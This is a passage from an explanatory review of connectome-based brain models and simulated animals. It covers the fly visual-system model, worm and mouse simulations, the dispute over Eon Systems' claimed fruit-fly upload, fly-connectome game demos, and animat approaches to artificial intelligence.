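*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used training to find separate properties for each cell type. It modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. A fly's eye is a lattice of nearly identical units, so the model used one wiring pattern, combined from several local maps, and repeated it across 721 columns. The model neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages because many neurons in this part of the brain don't spike.

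Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse. Ten synapses are therefore twice as strong as five between the same two types, but may be weaker than five between two other types. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the map.

To find the 734 numbers, the researchers showed the network video clips and trained it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small additional network, the decoder, turned the neurons' activity into an estimate. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly network had to detect the motion. The researchers used no recordings from flies in training. They used gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts each number in the direction that reduces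 the error.

The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction across the versions was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 detect motion. In the models, these cells did so in much the way that experiments suggest, by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point in the image.

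The models needed both the wiring and the training. With the correct wiring but random parameters, they predicted neurons' light preferences well but were poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers. Trained models built with only the connections between cell types, without the pattern of connections between individual neurons, did poorly overall.

### Why many settings fit the same data

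Even with the wiring and the task fixed, many combinations of parameters work about equally well. Some of these combinations differ only in how they scale a neuron's activity. In a network like this one, doubling a neuron's resting voltage and the strength of all its inputs doubles its activity. If the strength of its outputs is also halved, the neurons it connects to receive the same signal as before, so we can't tell from their behaviour which version is right.

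Other solutions use a different mechanism. In real flies, a type of motion detector called T4c prefers upward motion. The 50 trained versions fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the reversed group's error was less than 0.4% higher than the correct group's. In the reversed versions, two types of inhibitory neuron had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Each version had its own decoder, which could presumably learn to use a reversed signal.

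A single measurement can rule out many of the wrong solutions. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion, the two inhibitory neuron types were also correct. Sparse wiring helps too, because fewer connection strengths have to be guessed. The team tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, trying to reconstruct each network from a map of its connections. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the reconstructed neurons behaved much like the originals, with a median correlation of 0.85, but at 80% the correlation was only 0.38. Even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, which is another reason to want maps that include more of a synapse's chemistry.

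Shiu and colleagues point out that training on a task requires the task to be clearly defined. Motion detection is a good one because researchers have studied it for decades and can score the answers. A whole brain does many things at once, so it is much harder to say what task would determine its parameters.

### The roundworm after 40 years

No model can do everything the roundworm does, even though researchers have had its connectome since 1986 and an ordinary computer can easily simulate its 302 neurons.

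OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt. Its overview paper, *OpenWorm*, describes c302, a model of the nervous system, and Sibernetic, which simulates the body moving through fluid or gel. The simulated worm can move about in a basic way, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, it can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. They attribute this partly to missing measurements. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, so the modellers had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other animals. In the version they describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm's movements don't affect what its neurons sense.

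BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, closes this loop. Its neurons have many compartments and 14 types of ion channel, and they control 96 muscles in a soft body. As the simulated worm moves, the concentration of food it senses changes, and this alters the activity of its neurons. The worm zigzags towards the food as real worms do. The model can simulate the body and its surroundings in real time at 30 frames a second.

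The model's builders and reviewers disagree about how much of the nervous system it includes. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from the team's own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list expanding to the full network as future work. They also report that the team checked only five neurons against direct electrical recordings and inferred the parameters of the others from neurons with similar functions. The team adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance therefore partly reflects how well the fitting worked, and other synapse settings might have fitted equally well.

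Models of how worms switch between crawling forwards and backwards face the same difficulty. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reviews earlier models, some of which reproduce the switching with random jumps between states. Others use chaotic networks, which contain no randomness, and produce similar statistics, so recordings of when worms switch can't distinguish between these explanations.

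No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs in the worm, and recent experiments suggest that many of its rapid signals depend on neuropeptides.

The worm may also be an unusually hard case. Because it has so few neurons, each tends to have a specialised job, so a mistake about one neuron could matter more than in a larger brain. The fly model fits this idea because it succeeded even though all its neurons follow the same equation, but two circuits in one insect are not much evidence.

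### Measuring every neuron's effect on the others

Two neurons may be active together because one drives the other, or because a third neuron drives both. Researchers can't always tell which from a recording, but they can test it by switching on one neuron and seeing whether the other responds. Repeating this for every neuron would produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others.

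Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to do this kind of experiment systematically in the roundworm, to determine how every neuron's output depends on its inputs and then simulate the worm's full range of behaviour. The worm's 302 neurons form about 91,000 pairs, counting each direction separately, which is roughly four times as many as Randi and colleagues measured. Zanichelli and colleagues say the project would need thousands of hours of experiments, and that no detailed budget is public.

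An effectome would supply connection strengths that already include the effects of receptors, electrical synapses and chemicals that travel outside synapses. It would also rule out many of the rival models that fit passive recordings. However, because it covers only pairs of neurons, it could miss a neuron that responds only when two others fire together. The effects might also change when the animal is hungry or asleep. The proposal to measure each neuron's response to its inputs is therefore more ambitious than a map of pairs.

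Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would take billions of measurements. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to choose which neurons to test. Its analysis of the wiring suggests that small, largely independent groups of neurons account for much of the fly brain's activity, so stimulating one group should have little effect on the rest. If that's right, researchers could study the groups one at a time. But other analyses of the fly's wiring have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely, and only experiments can settle how far they do.

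### Zebrafish models and tests of prediction

The larval zebrafish connectome is unfinished, so most models of the fish cover single circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one proof of concept that uses measured connections to predict activity in the circuit that keeps the eyes still between movements. This circuit turns a brief command into a steady signal, which is a simple form of short-term memory. Other models have a simulated body and reproduce the optomotor response, in which a fish swims with a moving visual scene to keep its place in a current.

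Recordings of zebrafish brains can also be used to score models. In an activity-prediction benchmark, a program receives a stretch of recorded brain activity and must predict what each neuron will do next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the first standardised benchmarks also provide the wiring diagram, so researchers can test whether using it improves the predictions.

The same report describes a roundworm study that indicates how much data this takes. Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the training data reduced the error of one type of network by a factor of about 1.6. At that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

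These networks contained no model of the worm's neurons or synapses. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model reproduces the causes of the activity. Reproducing those causes is what distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want future tests to include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, such as switching off a neuron. A model that only continues familiar patterns is more likely to fail such tests.

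The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years. Whether that's realistic depends on what "full" means. The fly is already close to a minimal emulation, but a model that learns and has working neuromodulation would need data that nobody has begun to collect for a whole brain.

### Simulating a mammal's cortex

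Supercomputers have been able to run networks far larger than a fly's brain for many years. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several, including one with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. Simulating one second of its activity took about 41 minutes. No one had mapped a brain close to that size, so the programmers had to generate the connections. Such runs show what the hardware can handle but provide little evidence about any animal.

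In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the United States presented a much more detailed simulation of the mouse cortex, the outer part of the brain, run on the K computer's successor, Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the institutions involved, the model has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron is divided into many compartments. An animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state.

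The university calls the model a "virtual copy" of the mouse cortex, but very little of its detailed wiring can have come from a mouse. ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier* reports that the data came from the Allen Cell Types Database, which describes the shape and electrical behaviour of sampled cells, and the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which shows which regions send fibres to which others. Neither lists the synapses between individual neurons. Copying all of the largest detailed map of mouse cortex, the cubic millimetre with 523 million synapses, would supply only 2% of the model's 26 billion. At least 98% of the connections must therefore be statistical, chosen to match typical cells and regional pathways.

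The researchers are cautious. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the work shows the approach is technically feasible. He said simulations the size of a monkey's brain now look possible, but making them biologically realistic would take much more data and model building. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese team, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that the work was "only the first step".

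Smaller models of the mouse brain have the same limitation. The Allen Institute has modelled 230,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe detailed cortical models whose builders used algorithms to infer the connections. For the human brain, researchers have even less wiring data to copy. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human brain, but researchers have proofread only 104 neurons in the largest detailed map of human cortex.

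The fly model has about a seventieth as many neurons as the Fugaku cortex, and its neurons are much simpler. But it is much closer to a copy of an animal, because its connections come from one fly and researchers have tested its predictions on other flies. The number of neurons in a simulation is a misleading measure of progress towards artificial animals unless it is reported with the share of the wiring that has been measured.

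### What these models leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues, a group that includes Shiu and Arkhipov, rated published brain models on ten features. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model. The models mainly omit learning, neuromodulation, glia and hormones.

If the aim is intelligence, the lack of learning matters most. In the Shiu model, the synapses never change. Once the input stops and the last spikes die out, every neuron drifts back to −52 mV within about a tenth of a second, and the model keeps no trace of what happened. A simulated fly with this brain could taste something bitter after the same smell a thousand times without learning to avoid the smell. The Lappalainen model changes its parameters only during training, using a procedure that isn't based on fly biology, and they stay fixed afterwards.

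Researchers can model learning in small, well-understood circuits. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (Hironaka and Sumi, 2025) examines how roundworms remember the salt concentration in which they grew up and return to it. In the model, this memory depends on a change in how strongly one sensory neuron signals to others. Modelling learning across a whole brain would require rules for how each kind of synapse changes, which a single connectome can't show. A modeller could add an artificial learning rule instead. The resulting system might be capable, but much of its intelligence would come from the added rule, making it closer to brain-inspired AI than to a copy of an animal.

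Neuromodulation comes next, because animals use it to decide what to learn and what to do. Dopamine can signal that something good has happened and that the synapses involved should change. In the Shiu model, dopamine neurons only excite the neurons they connect to, so adding changeable synapses would not be enough to teach the fly from rewards. Hunger also makes a real fly's sugar-sensing circuit more responsive, but the model has no internal state, so it responds to sugar in the same way whether or not the fly is hungry.

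It's less clear how much glia and hormones matter for intelligence. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and they influence neurons over a range of timescales. Hormones travel through the body and can change behaviour for hours or days. Today's language models have neither, so some kinds of intelligence don't need them, but a copied brain might. Neurons evolved alongside glia and hormones, and a circuit that depends on them to keep its activity in balance might fall silent or fire uncontrollably without them.

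An emulation may also need the shape of neurons and their electrical synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that when BAAIWorm's builders removed either the branches of its neurons or its electrical synapses, the simulated worm had trouble moving forwards. This is weak evidence that an emulation needs them, since a network tuned with certain parts will often fail without them. A better test would be to tune a model without these parts from scratch on the same recordings, then see whether it predicts what a living worm does when an experimenter switches off one of its neurons.

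## Giving the brain model a body, and the disputed fly "upload"

A brain model on its own has nothing to sense and nothing to move. When the motor neuron MN9 fires in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, no proboscis extends, and the sugar signal stays exactly as strong as the experimenter set it. Embodiment means connecting a brain model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs change what it senses next. With a simulated body, the computer repeats a loop of four steps:

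1. It works out what the body is touching, tasting or seeing, and makes the matching sensory neurons in the brain model fire.
2. It runs the brain model for a few milliseconds.
3. It reads the activity of certain output neurons and translates it into commands for the body.
4. A physics engine, a program that calculates forces, friction and collisions, moves the body. This changes what the body senses, and the loop starts again.

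A connectome doesn't supply the numbers for the first and third steps. Someone has to decide how fast a taste neuron should fire when a leg touches sugar, and how sharply the body should turn when a steering neuron fires 50 times a second.

### Why a brain model can't move six legs

The neurons that drive a fly's leg muscles are in its nerve cord. More than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, where circuits turn those signals into coordinated steps. A descending neuron may make the fly walk faster or turn left, but the cord controls the timing of each leg.

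FlyWire, the map behind the Shiu model, stops at the neck. A model built from it can produce the signals that would enter the nerve cord but has no circuits to turn them into steps. Its builders need a substitute, usually a controller, a program that calculates how each joint should move to follow a command such as a speed or direction. Feeding is an exception, because the motor neurons of the proboscis are in the brain.

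Newer maps include the cord, so a model could in principle do without the controller. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault calls the cord a potential game changer for simulations (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The builders would still have to know which muscle each motor neuron pulls and how hard. Brunton, Abe and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to accurately identify thousands of the sensory and motor neurons in fly connectomes, and that the muscles in today's body models aren't realistic (*The digital sphinx*, 2026).

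### What Eon Systems built

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that wants to emulate the human brain, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. A cloud of simulated neurons lights up beside it. A few days later the company explained the system in a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

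Nearly all the parts came from published work. The brain is the Shiu model. A second model, the motion-detection network by Lappalainen and colleagues, calculates the activity of the fly's visual neurons and feeds it into the brain model. The body is NeuroMechFly, an open-source model by Wang-Chen and colleagues. Its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, it has 87 independent joints, and it runs in the MuJoCo physics engine. NeuroMechFly already had walking controllers and simulated vision and smell. Eon's contribution was to join these parts in a loop.

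To do this, the company picked a few neurons whose roles biologists had already studied and used them as controls for the body.

| Behaviour | Neurons that Eon's program reads |
|---|---|
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forwards | oDN1 |
| Cleaning the antennae | antennal descending neurons |
| Eating | MN9 |
| Escaping from a looming object | giant fibre (not yet used to move the body) |

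Eon used slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, not the brain model, to position the legs. The controllers' makers had trained them to imitate real flies. The company compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That's a reasonable way to study decisions such as when to turn, but the video looks like a fly mostly because of the leg movements, which the controllers produce.

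Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A neuron that fires 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in that time, so a command based on a single interval would be very coarse. Eon warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon Systems acknowledges other limits in the post. The company chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, and calls some of these choices arbitrary. The fly also inherits the Shiu model's lack of learning and of internal states such as hunger. The visual activity is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does, and the fly finds its food by invisible taste cues. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing neurons in the video show this visual model, so the part of the video that looks most like a working brain had little influence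 on the behaviour shown beside it. Eon Systems also says its results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover everything a fly does.

### The claim of an upload

The founders had been much less cautious. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", although he did mention that it couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the fly's body. His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were not watching an animation or "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", in a passage that Clark (2026) reproduces in *The First whole-brain emulation*. Wissner-Gross added that a mouse was now a question of scale, not of kind.

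The 91% figure matches the Shiu model's score on its 2024 predictions. Those predictions were about a brain without a body, so the figure can't measure the accuracy of the walking, cleaning and eating in the video. Wissner-Gross's description doesn't fit the walking either, because the walking came from a controller that had learned to mimic real flies.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. He wrote that the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence (Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026)). In a longer statement he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who will one day earn it. The economist Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's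 comment. Anders Sandberg, also an adviser and a co-author of the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, was more welcoming and looked forward to learning what works and what doesn't.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, objects that a capable body can hide the failures of a poor brain model. If the body's controllers already handle walking and balance, they will turn a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation argues that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. It also suspects that the virtual world is so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at any moment. If so, the video can't show whether the brain model is selecting between actions.

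Fly researchers wanted evidence they could check. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said Eon should compare the virtual fly with data from real ones on clearly defined measures. He also pointed out that the virtual fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was not even close to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the Shiu model includes rough estimates of both.

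People at Eon have responded differently to the criticism. Andregg stood by the word "upload" in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, but said that there are levels of uploading and that this fly was a minimum viable product rather than a perfect replica. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted more of the criticism. He agreed that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model (The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

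Shiu's wording is more accurate. His brain model was already close to a minimal emulation before Eon gave it a body, and the body did not make it a closer copy of a brain. The brain, the visual system and the body are also each based on a different fly.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the system because Eon released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger who isn't a neuroscientist describes rebuilding part of it on a laptop in about three days. The rebuilt fly shuffled forwards because the program was directly stimulating a neuron that makes flies walk, but the blogger at first thought it was heading for sugar. When the blogger tried to make it groom, its legs flailed wildly. The rebuild may differ from Eon's system in many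 ways, but it shows how easily a builder can mistake a forced movement for a decision.

The company also said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. By early October it did not appear to have published a scientific paper on the fly or any result from the mouse project. The deadline looks unrealistic, because mapping a mouse's connectome would alone take about five years, even by Schons's optimistic estimate. Emulating a mouse also involves problems other than scale. When asked about modelling a human brain, Andregg said the biggest uncertainty was how to model the neurons (Mindplex).

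### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues released an experiment designed to show that a convincing walk proves little. They connected the 302-neuron connectome of a roundworm to a simulated fly body and got the body to walk. Roundworms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a roundworm has neurons in total.

The body had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. The researchers fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. They did not change the worm's synapses, but trained an artificial neural network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The training used reinforcement learning and rewarded movements that matched recordings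 of walking flies. The resulting walk was highly realistic, but Brunton and colleagues describe it as biologically meaningless.

The worm's neurons also fired in rhythm with the steps, but this rhythm came from the legs through the sensors, so it doesn't show that the neurons were controlling the legs. Brain activity that matches behaviour isn't good evidence of an emulation either, if the body can impose the pattern.

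The trick works because of a technique called reservoir computing. A reservoir is a network of neurons with fixed connections. Its activity depends on both the current input and recent inputs, so it holds a short, scrambled record of what has just happened. In a common version,

r(t+1) = tanh(W r(t) + W_in u(t)),  y(t) = W_out r(t).

Here r is the activity of all the neurons, u is the input and y is the output. The function tanh keeps each neuron's activity between −1 and 1. The connections W and W_in stay fixed, and training changes only the output weights W_out. If the reservoir has enough neurons and their activity is varied enough, some combination of them will usually come close to the desired output.

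Engineers normally wire a reservoir at random, as ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024) explains, but the technique also works with a connectome. *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network* (Morra and Daley, 2022) examines how a fruit fly's wiring affects the performance of one kind of reservoir. This is a sensible question in brain-inspired AI, and answering it doesn't require the network to behave like a fly.

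Brunton and colleagues argue that a random network could work as well as their worm connectome, because the decoder does all the learning. They infer this from the design and don't report testing a random network, but the argument is hard to fault. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the evidence for the paper's main claim solid but asked for more analysis.

Whether the same criticism applies to Eon's fly depends on how the company joined brain to body. The Transmitter reported that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the pieces, and Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected this way might produce a walking fly. Eon's own post instead describes hand-picked links to controllers that had already learned to walk. If so, Turaga is probably right about the walking, but a random network probably wouldn't explain when the fly eats. The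 fly eats when MN9 fires, and there is no particular reason a random network would make MN9 fire in response to sugar.

### Flies that play Doom

Within days of the male fly map's release in September 2026, programmers had connected it to video games. AI coding tools made this easy. One developer said GPT Astra wrote all the code for her fly-brain version of *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario repeatedly jumps into a wall. Most of these projects were jokes. Mark Unthank, who said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do", got a simulated fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts (Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026)).

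In the game *Minecraft*, Evan Sinclair Smith of Georgia Tech built a fly that can fly, groom itself and look for food. Events in the game become inputs to a simulation of the connectome, and the simulated activity influences which action the fly takes. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), participants in the trend have stressed that such flies combine the wiring with rules written by people and aren't uploads. One fly needs a computer with at least eight processor cores to run in real time.

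The version of *Doom*, a 1990s shooting game, is more interesting because its developer, Alex Wormuth, tried to make the fly learn. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) describes how his program converts each frame into brightness signals for 3,335 light-sensing neurons and colour signals for another 811. Activity spreads through about 166,700 simulated neurons, and the program translates it into turning, moving or shooting. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons fire, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body (PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*).

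So far the fly hasn't learned to survive, even after thousands of rounds. Wormuth says it has killed an enemy but probably hasn't learned that this is how to win. An earlier version failed tests of conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a signal with a punishment. This isn't surprising, because the mushroom body is best known for learning about smells, and it's unclear how much useful information about a *Doom* corridor reaches it. The project still resembles animal learning more than a system that trains only an artificial output layer does, because it changes the part of the brain where a fly forms memories.

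*Beat Saber* is a virtual-reality game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault reports that the developer of the fly version admitted it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It hardly used its visual input. This can happen when the output layer has more adjustable weights than the song has frames. A five-minute song at 60 frames a second has 18,000 frames, while an output layer that read all 166,700 neurons would have 166,700 adjustable weights for each control. If the brain's activity were different enough in every frame, training could find weights that reproduced any sequence of movements, even if the fly detected no blocks.

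Mineault looked at the source code he could find for several demonstrations and concluded that most didn't have a genuine loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. Some trained a very flexible program on top of the connectome, and others trained the connectome's own weights as if it were an ordinary artificial neural network. He says the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. He welcomes the public interest and thinks some real science may come of it, but says getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

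Some of the press drew the opposite conclusion. Leong (2026) wrote in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that programmers were validating the map's usefulness in the real world by showing that it could turn arbitrary input into functional decisions, but a random reservoir can do that too. Nelson Spruston, who directs the Janelia campus, enjoyed the games but said the scientific goal is to learn how a fly's brain produces movement, since everyone already knows that it does.

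### A scrambled-wiring control

The most direct way to find out whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and see what changes. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends this control to anyone who combines connectomes with deep learning. The researchers make many copies of the model with the connections rearranged at random and give each copy the same body and task. If N scrambled copies are tested and k of them do at least as well as the real wiring, the probability of such a good result by chance is about

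p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

A virtual fly could be made to eat whenever MN9 fires. Shiu and colleagues ran the essential part of this control, without a body, in their shuffling test. MN9 responded to sugar in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights, so k is at most 1 and p is at most 2/101, or about 2%. The scrambled flies might still walk well, since the controller moves their legs, but they would almost never eat when they touched sugar. The real wiring therefore connects taste to feeding, and the controller accounts for the graceful walk.

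Now suppose the builders add a trained decoder that takes the whole brain as input and controls when the fly eats. They must train a new decoder for each scrambled copy, because the original was trained only on the real wiring. If the fly with the real wiring eats at the right time in 96% of trials, and 40 of the 100 scrambled flies do at least as well, then p is 41/101, or about 41%. The 96% score would then be little evidence that the real wiring matters, because a trained decoder can often match it with scrambled wiring.

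If scrambling changes how many connections each neuron has, or the balance of excitation and inhibition, the scrambled brain may fall silent or fire uncontrollably, and the real wiring will outperform it too easily. A fairer control keeps these features and changes only which neurons connect to which. *Sparse neural engagement in connectome-based reservoir computing networks* (2025) notes that the performance of random reservoirs varies greatly with their wiring, so one scrambled copy isn't enough.

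### Comparing the virtual animal with a living one

A model could pass the scrambling test and still be a poor copy, because wiring can be useful without working as it does in the animal. To check this, researchers can silence a neuron in the model, predict how the behaviour will change, and then silence the same neuron in living flies. DNa02 would be a poor choice for testing Eon's fly. Silencing it would impair steering, but only because the company had made it one of the steering controls. A better choice would be a neuron several synapses upstream that nobody had manually linked to a movement. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on feeding, with good results. The test can't be done on the worm-brained fly, because its neurons have no counterparts in a real fly.

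Researchers can also test the model in situations its builders didn't prepare it for. The *Beat Saber* fly fails as soon as the song changes. Researchers could expose Eon's fly to sugar and dust at once, or to sugar mixed with something bitter, and compare its choices with those of real flies. This would answer the Carboncopies Foundation's complaint that the fly's world has only one sensible action.

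Carboncopies Foundation also wants to examine the model's internal activity. Flies have a ring of neurons that serves as a compass, and the active spot on the ring moves as the fly turns. If the virtual fly turns by 90 degrees, the spot should move by the corresponding amount. The foundation would also check whether the brain's responses change with its internal state, and whether an upload carries the memories of one particular animal. No current model could pass the memory check, because nobody knows how to read a fly's memories from its connectome.

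To test learning, researchers could give the virtual fly an odour together with a punishment, then present the odour alone and see whether the fly avoids it. A second copy would receive the same odour and punishment at separate times. If both copies avoid the odour, the punishment has made the fly more cautious in general, and it hasn't learned the association. The output layer must stay fixed so that any learning has to happen in the connectome. Running the same experiment on living flies would then show whether the model learns at a realistic rate and forgets as they do. Wormuth's *Doom* fly has some of the components needed for such a test, but it hasn't yet been shown to learn anything.

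## Training animal behaviour without copying a brain

Models built from connectomes mostly can't learn, and even the fly that plays *Doom* hasn't yet learned to survive. Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring the wiring. They give a simulated animal a body, needs and a world to live in, and let it learn to stay alive. Others record how real animals move and train an artificial neural network to move a simulated body the same way.

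### Wilson's path from simple animals to AI

In 1991 Stewart Wilson, who had defined the animat, argued that AI researchers should start with whole animals. At the time they mostly wrote programs for particular human skills, such as playing chess. Wilson's animals would be very simple, but each would have to sense its surroundings, decide what to do and meet its own needs. Researchers would then gradually make the animals' world harder, so that surviving took more intelligence.

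Claes Strannegård of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has developed this plan with several groups of colleagues. In *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals*, Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues (2018) start from an older description of intelligence as repeatedly satisfying one's needs in varied situations by drawing on experience. This description fits bees as well as people. Strannegård and his colleagues hope to approach AGI by building animats that can cope with increasingly varied and complex environments.

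Their animat has several needs, such as water and energy, and each need has a level x between 0 and 1. The animat's vitality is the lowest of these levels, and the animat dies if its vitality reaches 0. With water at 0.8 and energy at 0.6, its vitality is 0.6. An average would be misleading, because no amount of water can make up for a lack of energy.

The reward for each need i is the change in its level:

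r_i(t+1) = x_i(t+1) − x_i(t).

Suppose a drink raises the water level from 0.8 to 0.9, while the effort lowers energy from 0.60 to 0.58. The reward is 0.1 for water and −0.02 for energy, and the animat keeps the two separate. For each need i, it stores an estimate, Q_i(b, a), of how action a will affect that need when the animat perceives b. It also records how reliable each estimate has been, so it treats estimates for actions with very mixed results as less certain.

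The animat can also have reflexes, such as drinking whenever it meets a blue liquid. When a prediction about a need is badly wrong, the animat adds to its memory a unit that recognises a particular combination or sequence of sensations. For example, if it drank from a green pool and unexpectedly lost energy, it could add a unit for "green and liquid" and learn to treat such pools differently.

In eight experiments, Strannegård and colleagues found that memories that could grow were more powerful than fixed ones, and that one design could work for many kinds of animals and environments. The skills tested were basic, such as eating, drinking and finding the way. The results support the idea that one learning method can suit different animals, but they don't show how well it would work in harder environments.

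### How an animal in Ecotwin makes decisions

In *The Ecosystem Path to AGI*, Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021) put artificial animals into a simulated ecosystem called Ecotwin, where they eat each other, reproduce and die. They argue that natural intelligence arose in ecosystems, partly because predators and prey had to keep outwitting each other. A simulated ecosystem might put the same pressure on artificial animals.

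Each animal has three separate networks. A reflex network forces or blocks certain actions, a happiness network turns what the animal senses into a single number, and a policy network chooses what to do. The policy network learns during the animal's life, while the other two can change only through evolution.

Take a newborn lamb, which might starve if it had to find its mother's milk by trial and error. At each time step, the program does the following:

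1. It reads the lamb's sensors, which measure touch, smell, and the glucose and oxygen in its blood.
2. The reflex network gives every possible action a value of 1 to force it, −1 to block it or 0 to leave it alone.
3. The policy network gives 1 to the action it has chosen and 0 to the rest.
4. The program adds the two values for each action, and the lamb performs every action with a total above 0.
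5. The happiness network calculates the lamb's new happiness. The change since the previous step is the reward, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy network.

If the lamb's mouth touches a teat while the policy chooses to walk forwards, both sucking and walking have a total of 1, so the lamb does both. If liquid covers its nose and the policy chooses to breathe in, the total is −1 + 1 = 0, and the lamb holds its breath. The policy can't override a reflex, because the total is at least 1 for any action a reflex forces and at most 0 for any action it blocks.

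The designer also decides what makes the lamb happy. If happiness rises with glucose and oxygen, the lamb can learn to move towards the smell of milk when it is hungry. Making happiness also rise with the smell of sheep would give the lamb a simple social instinct. The reward is the change in happiness, so the lamb can't collect extra reward by repeatedly going hungry and then eating, because the fall in happiness cancels the later rise.

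### What the simulated animals did

The first Ecotwin experiment had grass, deer and wolves. Deer were happier when they had more energy, and the smell of wolves also affected their happiness. The populations went through cycles in which grass increased, then deer, then wolves, before each declined again. Ecologists have long described such cycles with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For x prey and y predators, these are

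dx/dt = ax − bxy,  dy/dt = cxy − dy,

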